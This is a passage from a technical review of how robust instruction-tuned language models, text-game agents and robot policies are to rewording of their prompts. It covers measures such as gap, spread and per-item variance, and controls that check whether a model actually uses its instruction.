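Choi repeated the comparison on two models of roughly the same size as the largest Qwen3.

| Model | Spread before | After short instruction | After long instruction | Long minus short, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.0103 (0.0021 to 0.0173) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 0.0024 (−0.0013 to 0.0086) |
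| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 | −0.0009 (−0.0044 to 0.0027) |

Gemma shows the same pattern as Qwen3 in all three runs, but the effect is too small to be sure of. Mistral doesn't show it. Mistral's result also fits poorly with the idea that tuning on one instruction reduces the spread of any model that has room to improve, because its spread before tuning was larger than Qwen3-8B's and hardly changed. The choice of training instruction clearly mattered for one model, but the evidence that it matters for models of this size in general is weak.

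A more serious problem is that Choi never tested a tuned model on MS MARCO with the instruction used to tune it, although the separate experiment on product search did include the training instructions in the test. Suppose the 4B model tuned on the short instruction would have scored 0.80 with that instruction. Its spread over the ten new instructions would still be 0.0143, so it would look robust, but rewording the training instruction would lower its score by 0.076 on average. The published scores are consistent with a drop of that size or with no drop.

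Adding the three training instructions to the test would have taken little extra work. Each instruction would have been familiar to one version of the 8B model and new to the other two, which would have separated the effect of familiarity from differences in how easy the instructions are.

The models had been instruction-tuned before Choi began, so the ten paraphrases may not have been entirely new to them. But all the versions of Qwen3-8B that Choi tuned shared that earlier training, so it can't explain the difference between them.

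### Agents tuned on one prompt format

Aissi and colleagues included the comparison that Choi's MS MARCO test lacks. Their agents played two text games. In TWC, the agent tidies a room by putting objects where they belong, and in BabyAI-Text it moves around a grid to find and handle objects. At every step, the agent receives a text listing its goal, what it can see, what it is carrying and its possible actions.

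The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model gets no correct answers to imitate. It tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to a reward more likely. That is a different procedure from instruction tuning, but the wording comparison works in the same way. Four prompts present the same situation:

1. a list of the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory, each on its own line;
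2. the same parts in another order;
3. the parts enclosed in tags, as in a computer file;
4. a paragraph of ordinary prose.

The main agents trained on only the first prompt, for 500,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of TWC games that the two largest models completed. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, are in percentage points.

| Model | First prompt (seen) | Reordered | Tags | Prose | Seen–unseen gap | Spread over the three new prompts |
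|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 90 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| Flan-T5-2.7B | 93 | 89 | 84 | 74 | 10.7 | 7.6 |

LLaMA has the smaller spread over the new prompts but the larger gap. A test like Choi's, which covers only new wordings, would make LLaMA look more robust, even though its performance drops more without its familiar prompt. The spreads are rough because there are only three new prompts, but the example shows that the two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

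The gap is much more likely to come from familiarity with the first prompt than from that prompt being easier. Before any tuning, Aissi and colleagues tested two smaller versions of Flan-T5 on an easier form of the game, and both scored lowest with the first prompt. The smaller model scored 73 per cent with it and 75 to 83 per cent with the other three, while the larger scored 83 per cent with it and 86 to 90 per cent with the others. As a simple form of counterbalancing, they also trained these smaller agents on each of the other prompts in turn, and they report the same kind of overfitting.

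It is less clear what the agents had adapted to. LLaMA's largest loss, 18 points, came with the reordered prompt, which keeps nearly all the original words, so it was sensitive to layout more than to phrasing. The prose prompt changes the phrasing but also adds advice to look for things out of place and put them where they belong. That advice should help, so missing information can't explain Flan-T5's 19-point loss with this prompt. The extra text may have interfered, or the unfamiliar form may have hurt more than the advice helped.

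The paper doesn't describe a separate set of games for testing. If some test games also appeared in training, the agents could have memorised particular situations as the first prompt presents them, which would explain part of the gap. Small differences between prompts can also accumulate, because an agent has to choose well many times to finish a game. A loss of 15 points in completed games may therefore come from a smaller loss at each decision. One of the smaller agents, given the tagged prompt, went back and forth between two actions four times before it continued towards the goal.

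### How tuning on one wording can both help and hurt

Choi reports that tuning on one instruction usually made small models steadier, while Aissi and colleagues report that tuning on one prompt made agents dependent on it. The two findings can be reconciled because Choi compares models before and after tuning, while Aissi and colleagues compare tuned agents' performance on the familiar prompt and on new ones.

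The smallest agent, a Flan-T5 with 78 million parameters, shows both effects. Averaged over the four prompts, it completed 28 per cent of TWC games before tuning and 80 per cent after tuning on the first prompt. Its success rate with the first prompt was then above 90 per cent, so its average with the other three was at most about 77 per cent. No untuned Flan-T5 of this size or the next had completed more than 45 per cent with any prompt. Tuning therefore raised performance with new prompts by more than 30 points, but it also opened a gap of at least 13 points between the familiar prompt and the new ones. It is fair to call this gap overfitting, provided the term isn't taken to mean that the agent got worse with other wordings.

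Something similar may have happened to Choi's smaller models. They improved with every new wording, but the test does not show whether they improved even more with the trained one. Scores fell below their level before tuning only at 8B after tuning on the long instruction, where two of the ten dropped by 0.012 and 0.006. Both drops are small given how much the runs varied on the first of these two scores.

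The effect of tuning seems to depend on how well and how steadily the model did the task beforehand. A model that is poor and erratic at a task can improve a lot whatever wording it is tuned on, especially on its worst wordings. A model that is already steady has less to gain in this way, so any dependence on the training wording is easier to see. Choi's three model sizes fit this pattern, as does the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 in the agent experiment. Before tuning, its success rates with the four prompts did not differ significantly in either game, but after tuning on one prompt they did in both. However, this agent was steady at the start because it failed about equally often with every prompt, completing around 40 per cent of games, whereas Qwen3-8B was steady and good. Mistral-7B fits the pattern less well, since it was less steady than Qwen3-8B but gained little.

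The two experiments also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet separated their effects. Choi changed sentences, while the agents' prompts differed in the order and layout of everything the model read. Choi's models learned from labelled examples, and the agents learned from rewards. The agents' four prompts also include the trained one, which raises the measured variation. For LLaMA, the spread is 7.9 points over all four prompts but 3.5 over the three new ones.

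Both experiments compared the probabilities of fixed answers or actions, so answer format, at least, does not explain either result. When a model answers freely, its score can depend heavily on the form of its answers, as T0's did. *SpeechVerse* (2024), an early system for following instructions about recorded speech, was tuned on 11 tasks. On tasks outside its training, changing the prompts and the way the system produced its output improved results by up to 21 per cent. One change was constrained decoding, which restricts what a model can write.

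### What varied training wordings add

Aissi and colleagues also trained agents on all four prompts, choosing one at random for each game. They kept the total number of steps the same, so each prompt got about a quarter of the training. Fixing the total avoids a problem in Sadrieh's comparison, where more templates also meant more training.

When trained on all four prompts, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 completed an average of 87 per cent of TWC games across those prompts, compared with 83 per cent after training on a single prompt. In BabyAI-Text, the average rose from 63 to 85 per cent. These results show that a model can learn to handle several known wordings at once, although the agents trained on four prompts fell slightly short of the peak that single-prompt agents reached with their own prompt. The averages do not measure robustness to new wording, because the four-prompt agent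 was trained on every prompt used in the test and the single-prompt agent on only one.

For a proper test, the researchers wrote a fifth prompt that renamed the sections, changed their order and added a description of the setting. The figures are percentages of TWC games completed.

| Model | Four training prompts, average | Fifth prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-78M | 88 | 77 | 11 |
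| Flan-T5-780M | 87 | 80 | 7 |

Two models trained on four wordings still did clearly worse with a fifth. A third model, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, showed no significant difference between the fifth wording and the others, though it completed only 66 per cent of games with the fifth.

The experiment can't show whether training on four prompts helped agents with the fifth, because the paper gives no score for single-prompt agents on that prompt. The closest available figures don't suggest that it did. Single-prompt agents averaged at most about 77 and 81 per cent on the three prompts that were new to them, and four-prompt agents scored 77 and 80 per cent on the fifth. The fifth prompt may be harder than the other three, which would mean that variety did help, but these figures don't establish that.

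Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tuned some models on 400 varied prompts and others on a single prompt, then tested both on the same 50 prompts. In the version published in November 2025, which covers question answering, mathematical reasoning and tool use, accuracy with unseen prompts was 7 per cent higher with PAFT, their method of tuning on varied prompts, than with standard methods. The comparison between varied and single prompts changes the variety of wordings in tuning while holding the task and test wordings fixed. The agent experiment has no such comparison.

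Not all the test prompts were new, however. In the first version's appendix, some test prompts exactly match training prompts for three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and RACE (reading comprehension). Even if familiarity were worth 10 points, one repeated prompt would raise an average over 50 prompts by only 0.2 points. The matches matter more because they suggest that the two sets are similar. A training set of 400 prompts that contains exact copies of some test prompts probably contains near-copies of many others, in which case the test measures how well the model handles wordings within the range it was trained on.

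PAFT may look more successful than training agents on four prompts because its four hundred prompts cover the ways of asking a multiple-choice question quite densely, whereas four layouts leave a lot of room for a fifth that resembles none of them. The tasks and training methods differ too much to be confident of this. Like Choi's results, PAFT's include no separate score for the wordings used in tuning, so it is unclear whether varied prompts narrowed the gap between familiar and new wordings or raised scores on both.

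Aissi and colleagues tried another method that does not need many prompts. They rewarded the agent only for its actions under the first prompt. An additional training objective made its internal representation of a situation similar under all four prompts, and kept the representations of different situations apart. The other three prompts therefore appeared in training, but the agent never practised acting on them. With the fifth prompt, which was not used in training at all, the two Flan-T5 agents completed 92 and 86 per cent of games, 2 and 3 points below their averages over the other four. GPT-Neo completed 76 per cent, 10 points more than after ordinary training on four prompts.

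This is a smaller loss than four-prompt training produced on the same test, and it is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found when they trained for matching output probabilities. The explanation in terms of representations is plausible but incomplete. Before tuning, all three models represented two different situations in the same prompt format as nearly identical, and the same situation in two formats as quite different. Training on four prompts left this almost unchanged, yet the Flan-T5 agents did about equally well with all four in TWC. Evidently a model can behave consistently across wordings that it represents differently, as long as it was trained on each of them. Similar representations may matter mainly for wordings it was not trained on, but the evidence for that is one new prompt in one game.

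## Checking that the model reads the instruction

The most serious objection to measuring robustness on seen tasks is that the model may not need the instruction. For example, a model tuned on Quora question pairs may recognise the duplicate task from the two questions alone, if question pairs always came with that task in tuning. It could then ignore the instruction and still answer correctly, so its score would be the same under every wording.

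Tuning can even encourage a model to ignore the instruction. If every input of a certain kind comes with the same task, the model can infer the task from the input and learn the correct answers without using the instruction. Choi's search models are an extreme case because each was tuned on a single instruction. The smaller ones may have become steadier because they handled paraphrases better or because they learned to ignore the instruction, and we can't tell which from a test made up only of paraphrases.

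### Two separate requirements

The two questions about learning to swim mean the same thing, but one begins with "How" and the other with "What". Suppose we give both questions to three models under three instructions.

| Instruction | Correct answer | Ignores the instruction | Follows the instruction | Follows only familiar phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these two questions ask the same thing? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
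| Should I merge these two posts? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Do these two questions begin with the same word? | no | yes | no | no |

The first two instructions state the same task, so a stable model gives the same answer to both. The last states a different task with a different correct answer, so a responsive model changes its answer. The model that ignores the instruction is stable but unresponsive. The model that follows only familiar phrasing responds to the change of task but is unstable.

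One pair isn't enough to establish responsiveness, because a model that answers "no" to every unusual instruction would also pass. The test also needs pairs where the answer changes from no to yes. "What is a good first car?" and "What is a good age to retire?" are different questions that begin with the same word.

### Four controls

Researchers can check whether a model uses its instruction in four ways.

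| Control | Example | What a high score on the original task would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Only the two questions and the options "yes" and "no" | The input and options are enough to identify the task |
| Irrelevant instruction | The two questions with a remark about the weather between them | The same, in a prompt of ordinary length |
| Wrong instruction | "Do these two questions begin with the same word?" | The model ignores the instruction |
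| Inputs with several possible tasks | The sentence about Jack's basketball, which suits three tasks | The model uses the instruction |

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) applies the first control to multiple-choice questions to test whether models can infer the task from the question and options alone.

A wrong instruction should ask for a task that has a valid answer different from the original task's answer. If both tasks have the same correct answer, we can't tell from the model's reply which one it performed.

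When inputs suit several tasks, ordinary accuracy tests whether the model uses the instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would give the same reply about Jack all three times and be right at most once. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) makes the test harder by using inputs that themselves look like requests. In one example, the instruction is to correct the grammar of a request for a JavaScript function, so a model that writes the function has done the wrong task.

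### Misleading instructions in early models

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, some proper and others irrelevant or misleading. T0++, which had not been tuned on this task, scored 78 per cent with "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second sentence, and the same with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the test sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored only 52.7 per cent. T0++ scored 72 per cent when a remark about Middle English replaced the instruction.

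In most of the other experiments, Webson and Pavlick first trained the models on between 4 and 256 items, using the template under test and the correct answers for inference. These results are weaker evidence about whether models follow instructions. If the template is a question about sports news but the training answers are the correct ones for inference, the model should learn not to take the question literally.

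The text had some effect on the models. They did far worse when given only the two sentences, and T0++ scored significantly higher on average with proper instructions than with any other kind. The answer words mattered more than the instructions. After training on 32 items, ALBERT, a small language model, had a median accuracy 22.2 points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped, so that "no" meant a valid inference.

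Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, improved the test by choosing items for which the misleading instruction and the inference task had opposite answers. One item states that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and then that a female rabbit is a buck. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, but the two share many words. If the model is asked whether the statements share many words, "yes" follows the instruction and "no" suggests that the model is judging inference instead.

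People recruited online mostly did what the misleading instructions asked. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to perform natural language inference anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot between instructions. Flan-T5 is the most relevant to the objection because its tuning data did include natural language inference. It had apparently learned the task well enough to perform it when told to do something else.

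People also did the inference task when the instruction was irrelevant. With the remark about Middle English, they scored 0.79 and the four models between 0.67 and 0.83. Doing the obvious task is sensible when the prompt doesn't set one, so a high score with no instruction, or an irrelevant one, shows that the task is clear from the input. Only a wrong instruction tests whether the model would ignore a real one. For the same reason, Sun and colleagues' finding that familiar but wrong instructions did about as well as new, correct ones needs careful reading.

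### When learning the answer format looks like following instructions

To test what models learn from instructions during tuning, Kung and Peng cut the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions down to a list of labels, such as "Label: Yes. Label: No.", and removed the definitions for tasks without fixed labels. A T5 model with 770 million parameters learned almost as well from the reduced definitions as from the full ones. LLaMA-7B scored 59.2 per cent on unseen classification tasks after tuning with full definitions and 56.6 per cent after tuning with reduced ones.

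However, the prompts also contained one or two worked examples, which alone can identify a task. The researchers tested each tuned model with the kind of definition it had been tuned on. The experiment therefore shows that a full definition adds little when there are examples, but it doesn't show that a model tuned on full definitions ignores those definitions. Alpaca, which they tested without further tuning, did use the definitions for tasks with free-form answers. Its score on these tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the definition was missing, even with a worked example in the prompt.

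Their comparison with guessing is more troubling. T5 got 12.8 per cent of the unseen classification items right before instruction tuning, and 43 per cent after tuning on a single item per training task. Picking a permitted answer at random does about as well as the tuned model, so the gain may not mean that the model has learned to follow instructions for new tasks.

The score improved because the share of validly formed answers rose from 27 to 97 per cent. Dividing each score by the matching share gives the model's accuracy on valid answers, which was about 47 per cent before tuning and 44 per cent after. The model had learned to answer with a label but was no better at choosing the right one. Such a model would average about 43 per cent under any paraphrase that lists the same labels, so it would look robust to wording. With 200 items per task, the score rose to 52 per cent, so more tuning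 taught the model something beyond the format.

### Recent models told to answer incorrectly

The problem persists in large models. Murthy and Contractor (2024), in *KCIF*, added simple instructions to multiple-choice questions, such as changing the case of the answer, and found that these models' performance fell by 40 to 50 per cent.

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 with three wordings of a standard instruction and three of a contrary one. On RACE-M, a set of reading comprehension questions, the contrary instruction was to choose an incorrect option. The last column of the table shows how often the model still chose the correct option when told not to, as a percentage of the questions it got right under the standard instruction. Spreads across the three wordings are in brackets.

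| Model size | Accuracy, standard instruction | Correct answers kept under the contrary instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2 (1.0) | 95.7 (2.2) |
| 2B | 81.1 (0.1) | 98.0 (0.6) |
| 4B | 90.6 (0.3) | 80.7 (12.9) |
| 9B | 92.8 (0.1) | 25.1 (6.3) |
| 27B | 95.0 (0.1) | 4.2 (2.0) |

The 2B and 27B models both have a spread of 0.1 under the standard instruction, so they would appear equally robust in a paraphrase test. But when told not to give its usual answer, the 2B model almost always gave it anyway, while the 27B model hardly ever did.

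A model that chose at random among four options whenever it saw the contrary instruction would keep 25 per cent of its correct answers. The 9B model kept the same percentage, so its result could reflect a mixture of obedience and confusion. The 27B model kept 4 per cent, which is too low for guessing, because a model has to identify the correct option to avoid it that reliably.

The small models may also have failed because the task was too hard, rather than because they ignored the instruction. They had to find the correct answer and choose another in one step, since the test switched off step-by-step reasoning and immediately took the option letter with the highest probability. A contrary task no harder than the usual one, such as comparing the first words of two questions, would avoid this problem.

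Stability under the standard instruction was also a poor predictor of stability under the contrary one. The 9B model correctly identified the sentiment of sentences from financial news 93.9 per cent of the time, with a spread of 1.3. When told to give the opposite sentiment, it kept 57.3 per cent of its correct answers on average, with a spread of 47.5. For the spread to be that large, the model must have kept fewer than 7 per cent of them under one wording and more than 80 per cent under another.

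For arithmetic problems, the contrary instruction was to return twice the answer. The measure is the number of times the model returned the original answer, so any other number counts as following the contrary instruction. A better test would also check whether the model gave the answer the contrary instruction required.

### Robots given paraphrases and wrong instructions

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, combined paraphrases and wrong instructions in one design. They studied robot-arm policies, models that take a camera image and an instruction and output movements. Their simulated benchmark, LIBERO, has several groups of ten tasks. The developers of the published policies had tuned them on exactly one instruction per task.

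In the wrong-instruction test, the researchers gave the robot the training instruction for a different task, but kept the original task's starting state and still checked whether the robot completed the original task. These success rates are for OpenVLA-OFT, the stronger of the two policies they later retrained.

| Task group | Training instruction | Change with a paraphrase | Wrong instruction |
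|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.0 | −1.6 | 96.4 |
| Spatial | 96.8 | −1.0 | 74.4 |
| Goal | 100.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |

On the Object tasks, paraphrasing the instruction reduced this policy's success rate no more than replacing it with the wrong instruction did. The robot had to put a named item in a basket, and it nearly always fetched the item it had learned to fetch in that scene, regardless of the instruction. In four of the ten tasks, the item named in the wrong instruction was absent from the scene, but success on the other six was also 96 per cent. A paraphrase test on these tasks is therefore almost no evidence of how well the policy handles language.

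The Goal tasks are different because all ten take place in one scene. The robot may have to turn on the stove, open a drawer or put a bowl on a plate, and only the instruction identifies which. For these tasks, the researchers retrained the weaker policy, OpenVLA, on its original demonstrations paired with paraphrased instructions. They gave a comparison policy the same extra training with the original instructions.

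| OpenVLA on the Goal tasks | Training instruction | Paraphrase | Loss | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 76.0 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| Retrained on paraphrases | 78.4 | 74.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained on original instructions | 78.0 | 34.4 | 43.6 | not tested |

The score of zero under wrong instructions means that the retrained robot never completed the original task when told to do another. The test didn't score whether it did the other task, so a confused robot that did neither would also get zero. The success rates under correct instructions are better evidence that the robot reads the instruction. A policy that ignored the instruction would behave much the same way in all ten tasks and complete about one in ten. The retrained robot completed about three-quarters, so it must have used the instruction.

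However, the reduction from 36.8 to 4.0 points does not measure robustness to unseen wordings, because the test paraphrases were in the pool used for retraining. Li and colleagues report no result for this policy on the Goal tasks with held-out paraphrases, though they did test held-out paraphrases in two other comparisons.

| Policy and tasks | Loss before retraining | Retrained on paraphrases | Retrained on original instructions |
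|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 28.0 | −2.0 (a gain) | 26.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

In both cases, retraining on paraphrases removed most or all of the loss on unseen wordings, and success under wrong instructions stayed near zero (2.8 per cent and 0). The OpenVLA-OFT result comes closest to answering the objection, because it combines a seen task, held-out wordings and a scene that doesn't reveal the task. The effect is smaller, though, because this policy had lost only 8 points before retraining. On the Spatial tasks, the held-out paraphrases were also somewhat easier for OpenVLA than the others, lowering its success by 28 points instead of 38 before retraining.

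A language model approved all the paraphrases, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 used in the tests changed the task. Training a policy to perform the same actions under such instructions rewards it for overlooking small differences in meaning. Testing it with instructions for an entirely different task would not reveal this problem, so the wrong instructions should include near misses, such as putting the bowl beside the plate instead of on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether retraining made the policy insensitive to real changes of task.

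These effect sizes shouldn't be applied to language models. OpenVLA is built on a language model, but its developers tuned each version on ten fixed sentences, while instruction-tuned language models see thousands of tasks and often several wordings of each. Small errors can also accumulate over a robot's many steps, as they can for the agents in text games. The study still shows that training can reduce a model's dependence on exact wording without making it ignore the instruction. The design also works for text, with questions about a passage replacing the starting states and the model tuned on several tasks that use the same passages.

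### What each result allows one to claim

Both properties vary by degree, and one should judge responsiveness against the rate expected from guessing. If we simplify by treating each property as either present or absent, a test on a seen task has four possible outcomes.

| Under paraphrase | When the meaning changes | What one can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Responsive | The model is robust to the wordings tested and uses the instruction to tell the tested tasks apart. |
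| Stable | Unresponsive | The model performs its usual task reliably on these inputs. Its stability is no evidence that it can handle new wordings. |
| Unstable | Responsive | The model uses the instruction but is not robust to its wording. |
| Unstable | Unresponsive | The text of the instruction affects the answers, but there is no evidence that its meaning does. Guessing or low ability may explain the variation. |

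## Measuring robustness to wording

Suppose a researcher gives a model *N* items under each of *K* wordings of one task. The answer to item *i* under wording *j* gets a score *s*(*i*, *j*), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measures of robustness summarise this *N* × *K* grid of scores in different ways.

### Four measures

Let *m*(*j*) be the average score under wording *j* over all items, and *a*(*i*) the average score on item *i* over all wordings.

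> gap = average of *m*(*j*) over seen wordings − average of *m*(*j*) over unseen wordings
>
> spread = √( Σ (*m*(*j*) − mean of all *m*(*j*))² / (*K* − 1) )
>
> worst-wording score = the smallest *m*(*j*)
>
> per-item variance = the average over items of Σ (*s*(*i*, *j*) − *a*(*i*))² / *K*

With right-or-wrong scores, the variance for one item is *a*(*i*) × (1 − *a*(*i*)). It is zero if the model is always right or always wrong on the item, and is highest, at 0.25, if the model is right for exactly half of the wordings.

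| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Gap | How much does the model lose when a user departs from the wordings used in tuning? |
| Spread | How much does the average score depend on which wording one picks? |
| Worst-wording score | How badly can an unlucky choice of wording turn out? |
| Per-item variance | How often does the wording decide whether a particular answer is right? |

These three models are invented. Each was tuned on one wording and tested on that wording and four new ones. The spread covers only the four new wordings.

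| Model | Seen wording | New wordings | Gap | Spread | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 90, 80, 60, 50 | 0 | 18.3 | 50 |
| E | 90 | 71, 70, 70, 69 | 20 | 0.8 | 69 |
| F | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model D has no gap because its gains on two new wordings cancel its losses on the other two, but its users' results will depend heavily on how they phrase the request. Model E loses about 20 points on every new wording, with little variation between them. Model F has a gap and spread of zero because it always fails, so neither figure means much without the average score.

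The worst-wording score has its own weakness, because it falls as one tests more wordings. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, the worst of five wordings will score about 74 on average and the worst of twenty about 71, so worst scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings. They can still reveal poor performance that an average hides. Sadrieh cites a result from Cao and colleagues (2024) in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4 per cent with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best.

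### What one trained wording was worth

Calculating a gap requires a test that includes the tuning instruction. Choi left it out of the passage-ranking test but included it in a second experiment, on ESCI, a collection of Amazon shopping queries with products labelled as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. Choi counted only exact matches as relevant. Choi wrote ten instructions, E1 to E10, and tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 query-product pairs, using E1 in three runs and E10 in another three. Choi then tested every tuned model with all ten instructions.

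The table gives the percentage of correct answers in free generation. The last column and all the gaps and differences below were calculated from Choi's published averages.

| Model | E1 | E10 | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 64.83 | 66.50 | 65.60 |
| Tuned on E1 | 70.28 | 68.28 | 66.66 |
| Tuned on E10 | 68.78 | 69.61 | 66.49 |

There are at least three ways to estimate what it was worth to have trained on a wording, and they disagree.

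| Estimate | For E1 | For E10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: trained wording minus the average of the other nine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Gap minus the same difference before tuning | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Same wording, model tuned on it minus model tuned on the other | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The tuned model scored 70.28 with E1 and averaged 66.84 with the other nine wordings, a gap of 3.44 points. Because this compares different wordings, the gap would also be positive for an instruction that was simply easier to follow. Before tuning, though, the model scored 0.9 points lower with E1 than with the other nine. Correcting for that difference raises the estimate to 4.3 points. E10 started 1.0 points ahead of the others, so the same correction lowers its estimate to 1.9 points.

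The correction assumes that an easy wording stays equally easy after tuning, but the table shows that it does not. Before tuning, scores with E1 were 0.8 points lower than with the eight instructions that neither model trained on. The model tuned on E10 scored 2.3 points higher with E1 than with those eight, although it had no training on E1 in this experiment. Something about learning the product task, even under a different instruction, made E1 a good instruction.

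The last estimate avoids this problem by holding the wording fixed and changing the model. But it measures the advantage of training on E1 over training on E10, and the more useful baseline would be a model trained on nothing similar to E1. If the two instructions are similar, the model tuned on E10 already benefits from some familiarity with E1, and 1.5 points is too low. The paper prints neither instruction, so we can't tell how similar they are. Of the three estimates, I would trust this same-wording comparison most, as a cautious estimate.

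Variation between training runs makes even that uncertain. With E1, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.85 points for the model tuned on it and 0.68 for the other. The difference of 1.5 points therefore has a standard error of about 0.6 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to 3.2. The runs varied less with E10, where the interval is about 0.4 to 2.2.

These intervals cover only the variation between runs on one set of test items. The scores before tuning are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests that the test had 600 items. In that case, 1.5 points is nine answers. If one run was right and another wrong on a tenth of the items, the choice of items alone would give the difference between their scores a standard error of about 1.3 points. Choi publishes no confidence intervals for this experiment. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that familiarity helped a little, but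 poor evidence of the size of the effect.

### How the scoring method changes the spread

Choi ran the ESCI test mainly to compare free generation with forced choice. In free generation, the model generated up to six tokens, always picking the most probable next token. The "new only" columns exclude the trained wording both before and after tuning, and their values are again calculated from the published averages. Every figure is a spread in percentage points.

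| Tuning | Free generation, all ten | Free generation, new only | Forced choice, all ten | Forced choice, new only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On E1 | 1.21 → 1.41 | 1.25 → 0.84 | 1.36 → 1.19 | 1.39 → 0.78 |
| On E10 | 1.21 → 1.71 | 1.24 → 1.49 | 1.36 → 1.38 | 1.33 → 1.09 |

Over all ten wordings, tuning increased the spread in free generation for both models. Under forced choice, the spread fell for one model and barely changed for the other. Badly formed answers can't explain this difference, since 99.8 per cent of the generated answers were valid overall, and at least 99.3 per cent were valid for every instruction. Choi concludes that the choice of scoring method can change the conclusion about robustness even when the model follows the format almost perfectly.

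There is a simpler explanation for the model tuned on E1. Its spread in free generation rose because its score on E1 moved away from its scores on the other wordings. Over the nine new wordings alone, the spread fell in both free generation and forced choice. (The "new only" figures after tuning are somewhat low because they use scores averaged over three runs. Over all ten wordings, the same shortcut gives spreads 0.04 to 0.12 points below the published ones, too little to explain either fall.) As with the agents' prompts, a spread that includes the trained wording combines dependence on that wording with variation among the others, and here the dependence grew even though the variation shrank.

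The two methods still give slightly different results for the model tuned on E10. On any single wording, their accuracies differ by at most 1.2 points, or about seven items. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to say whether the difference would hold on another test set.

Scoring can matter far more than this. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks and, as Sadrieh reports, found that paraphrasing the prompt changed the models' ranking. Such results helped establish the view that language models are very sensitive to prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with twelve templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. One method used answer probabilities or fixed extraction rules.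 In the other, a second language model judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

The contrast was greatest for Gemma-2-9B on the harder ARC science questions. Scored by probability, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a spread of 0.28. Scored by a judge, its accuracy had a spread of 0.005. The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but twelve scores with a spread of 0.005 can't lie more than about 0.024 apart, so 0.017 may have been intended. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25, which suggests that under some templates the probabilities bore almost no relation to the model's answers. Hua and colleagues' templates also varied the answer format, for instance by replacing letters with numbers, so the variation isn't purely an effect of instruction wording.

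Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if two templates order the models identically, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on those questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so rankings still differed considerably between templates despite better scoring. On mathematics problems, rules that recognise equivalent expressions did as well as the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

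The choice of judge can also affect the result. Hua and colleagues tried two judges on the ARC questions and found them consistent in their average scores, but the spread for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers. A lenient judge may be unsuitable for some purposes. If a program will read the model's answers, an answer in the wrong form is a failure, so the strict score is the relevant one.

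Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates make little difference. I draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because whether the model was right depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions, and for almost half of those from GPQA Diamond. The benchmark averages stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, which doesn't help a user who asks one question.

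### Variation on single items

A model tested with five wordings might fail on a different fifth of the items under each one. It would score 80 per cent under every wording, so its gap and spread would be zero, even though every item would have a wording that produces a wrong answer. The per-item variance would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and it is the only one of the four measures that would show the problem.

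Sadrieh uses this as the main measure of robustness, but averages it only over solvable items, which are those the model answers acceptably under at least one template. A generated answer counts as acceptable if its Rouge-L score is at least 0.375 on a 0-to-1 scale.

The restriction deals with a model that always fails, but it also means that two models are judged on different items. Suppose one model gets half the items right under every wording and the rest wrong under every wording. A second model also gets the first half right under every wording, and it gets each remaining item right under one wording in five. The second model is never worse, but its variance over solvable items is 0.08, while the first model's is zero. Low variance is therefore a good result only if the average score has not fallen.

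Sadrieh compared shuffling all templates together with Prompt-TIES, which computes a separate parameter update for each template and then, for each parameter, averages only the updates whose direction matches the majority. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two methods look almost identical overall but differ on individual items.

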